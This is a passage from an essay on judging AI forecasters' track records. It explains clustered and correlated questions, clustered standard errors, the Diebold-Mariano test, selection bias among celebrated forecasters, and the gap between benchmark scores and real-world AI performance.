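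Clusters raise these numbers. If the questions come in clusters of m, and the score differences within a cluster correlate at ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This is the same factor that reduces correlated forecasts to their effective number. For clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and

64 × 5.5 = 352

The researcher needs 352 questions, or about 35 clusters. Asking more questions within each cluster helps little, because the researcher would still need 32 clusters even with unlimited questions in each. If all the AI questions that resolve in a year formed one cluster, confirming an advantage of this size would take at least 32 years.

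Larger differences in accuracy take fewer questions to detect. In the 2022 tournament, the educated members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, and 38 questions were too few to tell whether that gap was real.

Recent contests between people and AI forecasting programs show how noisy the scores can be. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero is a tie. The p-value was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the professionals would have needed a lead of more than six points to show that they were better. In late 2024, even a lead of 8.9 points was not statistically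 significant.

### Standard errors for clusters

A researcher who has grouped the questions can calculate a standard error that allows for the clusters. Suppose one forecaster leads another by 0.20 on ten mathematics questions, 0.10 on ten programming questions and 0.15 on ten revenue questions, but trails by 0.05 on ten public opinion questions. The average lead is 0.10. If the standard deviation across all 40 questions is 0.2, the ordinary standard error is 0.032 and the lead looks like 3.2 standard errors.

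A clustered standard error depends on how much the results vary from one cluster to another. When the G clusters are the same size, it is

√[ Σ(cluster's average lead − overall lead)² / (G(G − 1)) ]

The four clusters differ from the overall lead by 0.10, 0, 0.05 and −0.15, and their squares add up to 0.035. The standard error is √(0.035/12), or 0.054, so the lead is only 1.9 standard errors. With four clusters, the usual threshold is about 3.2 standard errors instead of two, because four results give a poor estimate of how much clusters vary.

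Another method is to resample whole clusters. The researcher draws four clusters at random from the four available, allowing repeats, keeps every question in each one drawn, and recalculates the average lead. After thousands of repetitions, the spread shows how much the lead depends on particular clusters. Drawing single questions instead would break up the clusters and make the lead look too certain. In this example, the lead disappears or reverses in 3.5% of the possible draws, but resampling usually understates the uncertainty when there are so few clusters.

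A simpler check is to count how many clusters each forecaster wins. If two forecasters are equally good and each cluster is equally likely to favour either, there is a 12.5% chance that one of them will win all four. The chance of one forecaster winning every cluster falls below 5% only with six or more clusters.

The hardest step is deciding which questions belong in the same cluster. Mathematics and programming scores both depend on general progress in AI, so a cautious researcher would merge them, leaving only three clusters. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with scores on the other three benchmarks in the survey, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. Revenue also depends partly on what AI can do. If the researcher wrongly treats related clusters as unrelated, no standard error can correct the mistake.

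### Forecasts that overlap in time

Repeated forecasts create a similar problem. Suppose two people forecast an index of AI capabilities one year ahead, every quarter for four years. Each makes 16 forecasts, but neighbouring forecasts cover three of the same quarters, so one surprise affects up to four forecasts in a row.

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano devised a test that can allow for this. It takes the difference between the two forecasters' losses, such as their squared errors, for each period. It then divides the average difference by a standard error that includes the correlations between nearby periods:

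variance of the average ≈ (γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …) / T

T is the number of periods, γ₀ is the variance of the loss difference, and γ₁ is the covariance between one period's difference and the next. If one forecaster is always more bullish than the other by the same amount, and every quarter brings surprises of similar size, the loss differences correlate at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 when they are one, two and three quarters apart. The variance is then 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times what it would be for independent forecasts, so the 16 forecasts provide as much evidence as four independent ones.

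The test suits a quantity that people forecast repeatedly, such as next year's index. It is much less suitable for daily scores on one yes-or-no question, because all those scores depend on a single outcome and no formula can make up for the lack of a second. A researcher comparing forecasters on such questions should first reduce each question to one score per person, then allow for clusters of questions.

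### People who became known for being right

Most readers hear about forecasters after journalists or other forecasters notice a success, so the records they see overstate the forecasters' skill. Suppose 1,000 people who know nothing about the subject each guess the answers to ten unrelated yes-or-no questions. On average, about one of them gets all ten right. If all ten answers depend on whether AI progress is fast, and everyone guesses "fast" or "slow", about 500 people get all ten right. Perfect records are therefore common when questions are this closely related.

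According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published what it said was a solution to one of those problems, though mathematicians have not yet fully checked it. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who had predicted this. Schmidt may have understood something the researchers missed, but so many public figures make predictions about AI that somebody was likely to have made a bold one that came true.

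The top scores in AI Digest's survey of 421 people raise the same doubt. If everyone had been equally skilled and scores had varied only by luck, the top score would typically have been about three standard deviations above average. Two entrants with established reputations, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, came third and 14th. A person placed at random would have had only a 3% chance of finishing in the top 14. But to judge how much skill these results show, a reader would also need to know where the other well-known entrants finished.

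A fairer test starts when the forecaster becomes known and counts only later forecasts, including the dull ones. It should also compare the hit rate with how likely the events were. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions. The hit rate is 53%, but according to the report, most of the predictions concerned unlikely events, such as one particular company's takeover failing. A forecaster who is right half the time about events with a one-in-ten chance is very good. Without a probability for each event, though, readers can't tell whether these events were that unlikely. The report's team also chose the predictions and published the verdicts.

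### Corrections learned from one surprise

Forecasters who try to learn from a large miss risk correcting for a surprise that may not happen again. In AI Digest's survey, some people forecast FrontierMath scores before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and others did so afterwards. o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this immediately exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later found that the earlier group's median had been about 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high.

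The later forecasts were still much better, so it was right to react. How far a forecaster should correct depends on how much of the miss reflects a lasting bias. Suppose lasting biases and one-off surprises are typically the same size. After one miss, the best correction is half the miss. After five misses, it is five-sixths of their average if the causes were unrelated, but still only half if all five came from the same surprise.

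Todd says he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. That is encouraging, but the faster trend continued throughout that period, so his later forecasts mostly tested the same belief again. We can't yet know how quickly he would notice a slowdown.

Corrections based on who was wrong can also go out of date. A reader of the 2022 tournament results might have started adjusting superforecasters' dates to be earlier than experts'. But by the LEAP survey of spring 2026, superforecasters had become the more bullish group. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Good results are no more reliable as a guide. In a 2022 follow-up to the 2016 survey, researchers put some similar tasks about five years away, although ChatGPT could do them within months.

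### From benchmarks to real work

Readers mostly want to know who will be right about larger milestones, such as AI that can do a company's research. So far, it has been hard to link accuracy on benchmark questions to accuracy on those milestones. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored very similarly on the benchmark questions to those who expected it later (p = 0.39), so a year of benchmark results did little to show which group's dates were better. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks. With only 38 resolved questions, the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship, but the result gives readers no reason to adopt the long-term views of the most accurate short-term forecasters.

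Knowing how AI develops does not guarantee an accurate date for a milestone either. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford the computing power that human-level AI might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that she was right about most of what her critics disputed, including that more computing power would keep improving AI. Yet her central date was in the 2050s, which now looks about 20 years too late to most people in the field, though their judgment is also a forecast because the milestone hasn't arrived.

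In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam makes the most direct objection to relying on benchmarks, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. On real work, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

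If Naam is right, someone could forecast every benchmark correctly and still expect the automation of research far too soon. Marcus makes a related point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* about METR's best-known graph. The graph covers only software tasks and counts a system as capable if it succeeds half the time, though an employer may need it to succeed 99% of the time.

Part of Naam's gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of between three and four. Staff may also give better AI systems harder work of the same length, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the systems improved. Google's figures cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

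A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay the milestones by about five doublings, or 20 months if the time horizon doubles every four months. Naam also found slower growth at OpenAI, which is more serious because it would widen the gap every month, but a few months of data from one company can't show whether it will last.

By contrast, AI revenue, which measures what customers will pay for AI in actual use, grew faster than even the optimists in AI Digest's survey expected. But forecasters who predicted that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth by now have also been right, as Todd and Hanania observe. A forecaster's records on benchmarks, revenue and wider economic effects should therefore count separately. Someone with a good record on all three would be a better guide to large milestones than someone with three times as many benchmark questions.

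### Evidence about one belief

A clustered record can still be good evidence about the belief it tests. In the bull and bear example, given how many scores AI reaches in each kind of year, the bull's 80% implies a 5/6 chance that the year will be fast, and the bear's 40% implies a 1/6 chance. A fast year is five times as likely on the bull's view as on the bear's. After a fast year, a reader who had found the two views equally plausible should give the bull's an 83% chance of being the better one.

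If the reader had treated the ten benchmarks as independent, the bull's nine successes and one failure would have multiplied the odds by 2⁹ × (0.2/0.6), or about 171, and raised the probability to over 99%. The correct update is far smaller but still substantial for a single year.

Extra questions in a cluster help establish how fast AI progressed, even when they add little evidence about who is the better forecaster. AI is three times as likely to reach any one of the ten benchmark scores in a fast year as in a slow one, so a single success would leave real doubt about which kind of year it was. Nine successes out of ten are about 2,800 times as likely in a fast year.

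Most AI milestones depend heavily on the pace of progress, so it is useful to know who judged that pace correctly. But the bear can see the results too, and once both forecasters have adopted the observed pace, the bull's past success matters only if it came from an understanding that will also help predict the next change. The bull could show that understanding by forecasting a slowdown before it happens, or by predicting which benchmarks will rise fastest, since a general belief in rapid progress gives no advantage there.

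Organisers can help by asking questions that don't all favour forecasters with the same belief. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a survey, made with AI Digest, that covers benchmark scores, revenue, coding uplift and public opinion. The group chose the developments it considers most important, so its own view of AI may have shaped the list. To counter this, organisers could let people who expect slow progress write half of the questions.
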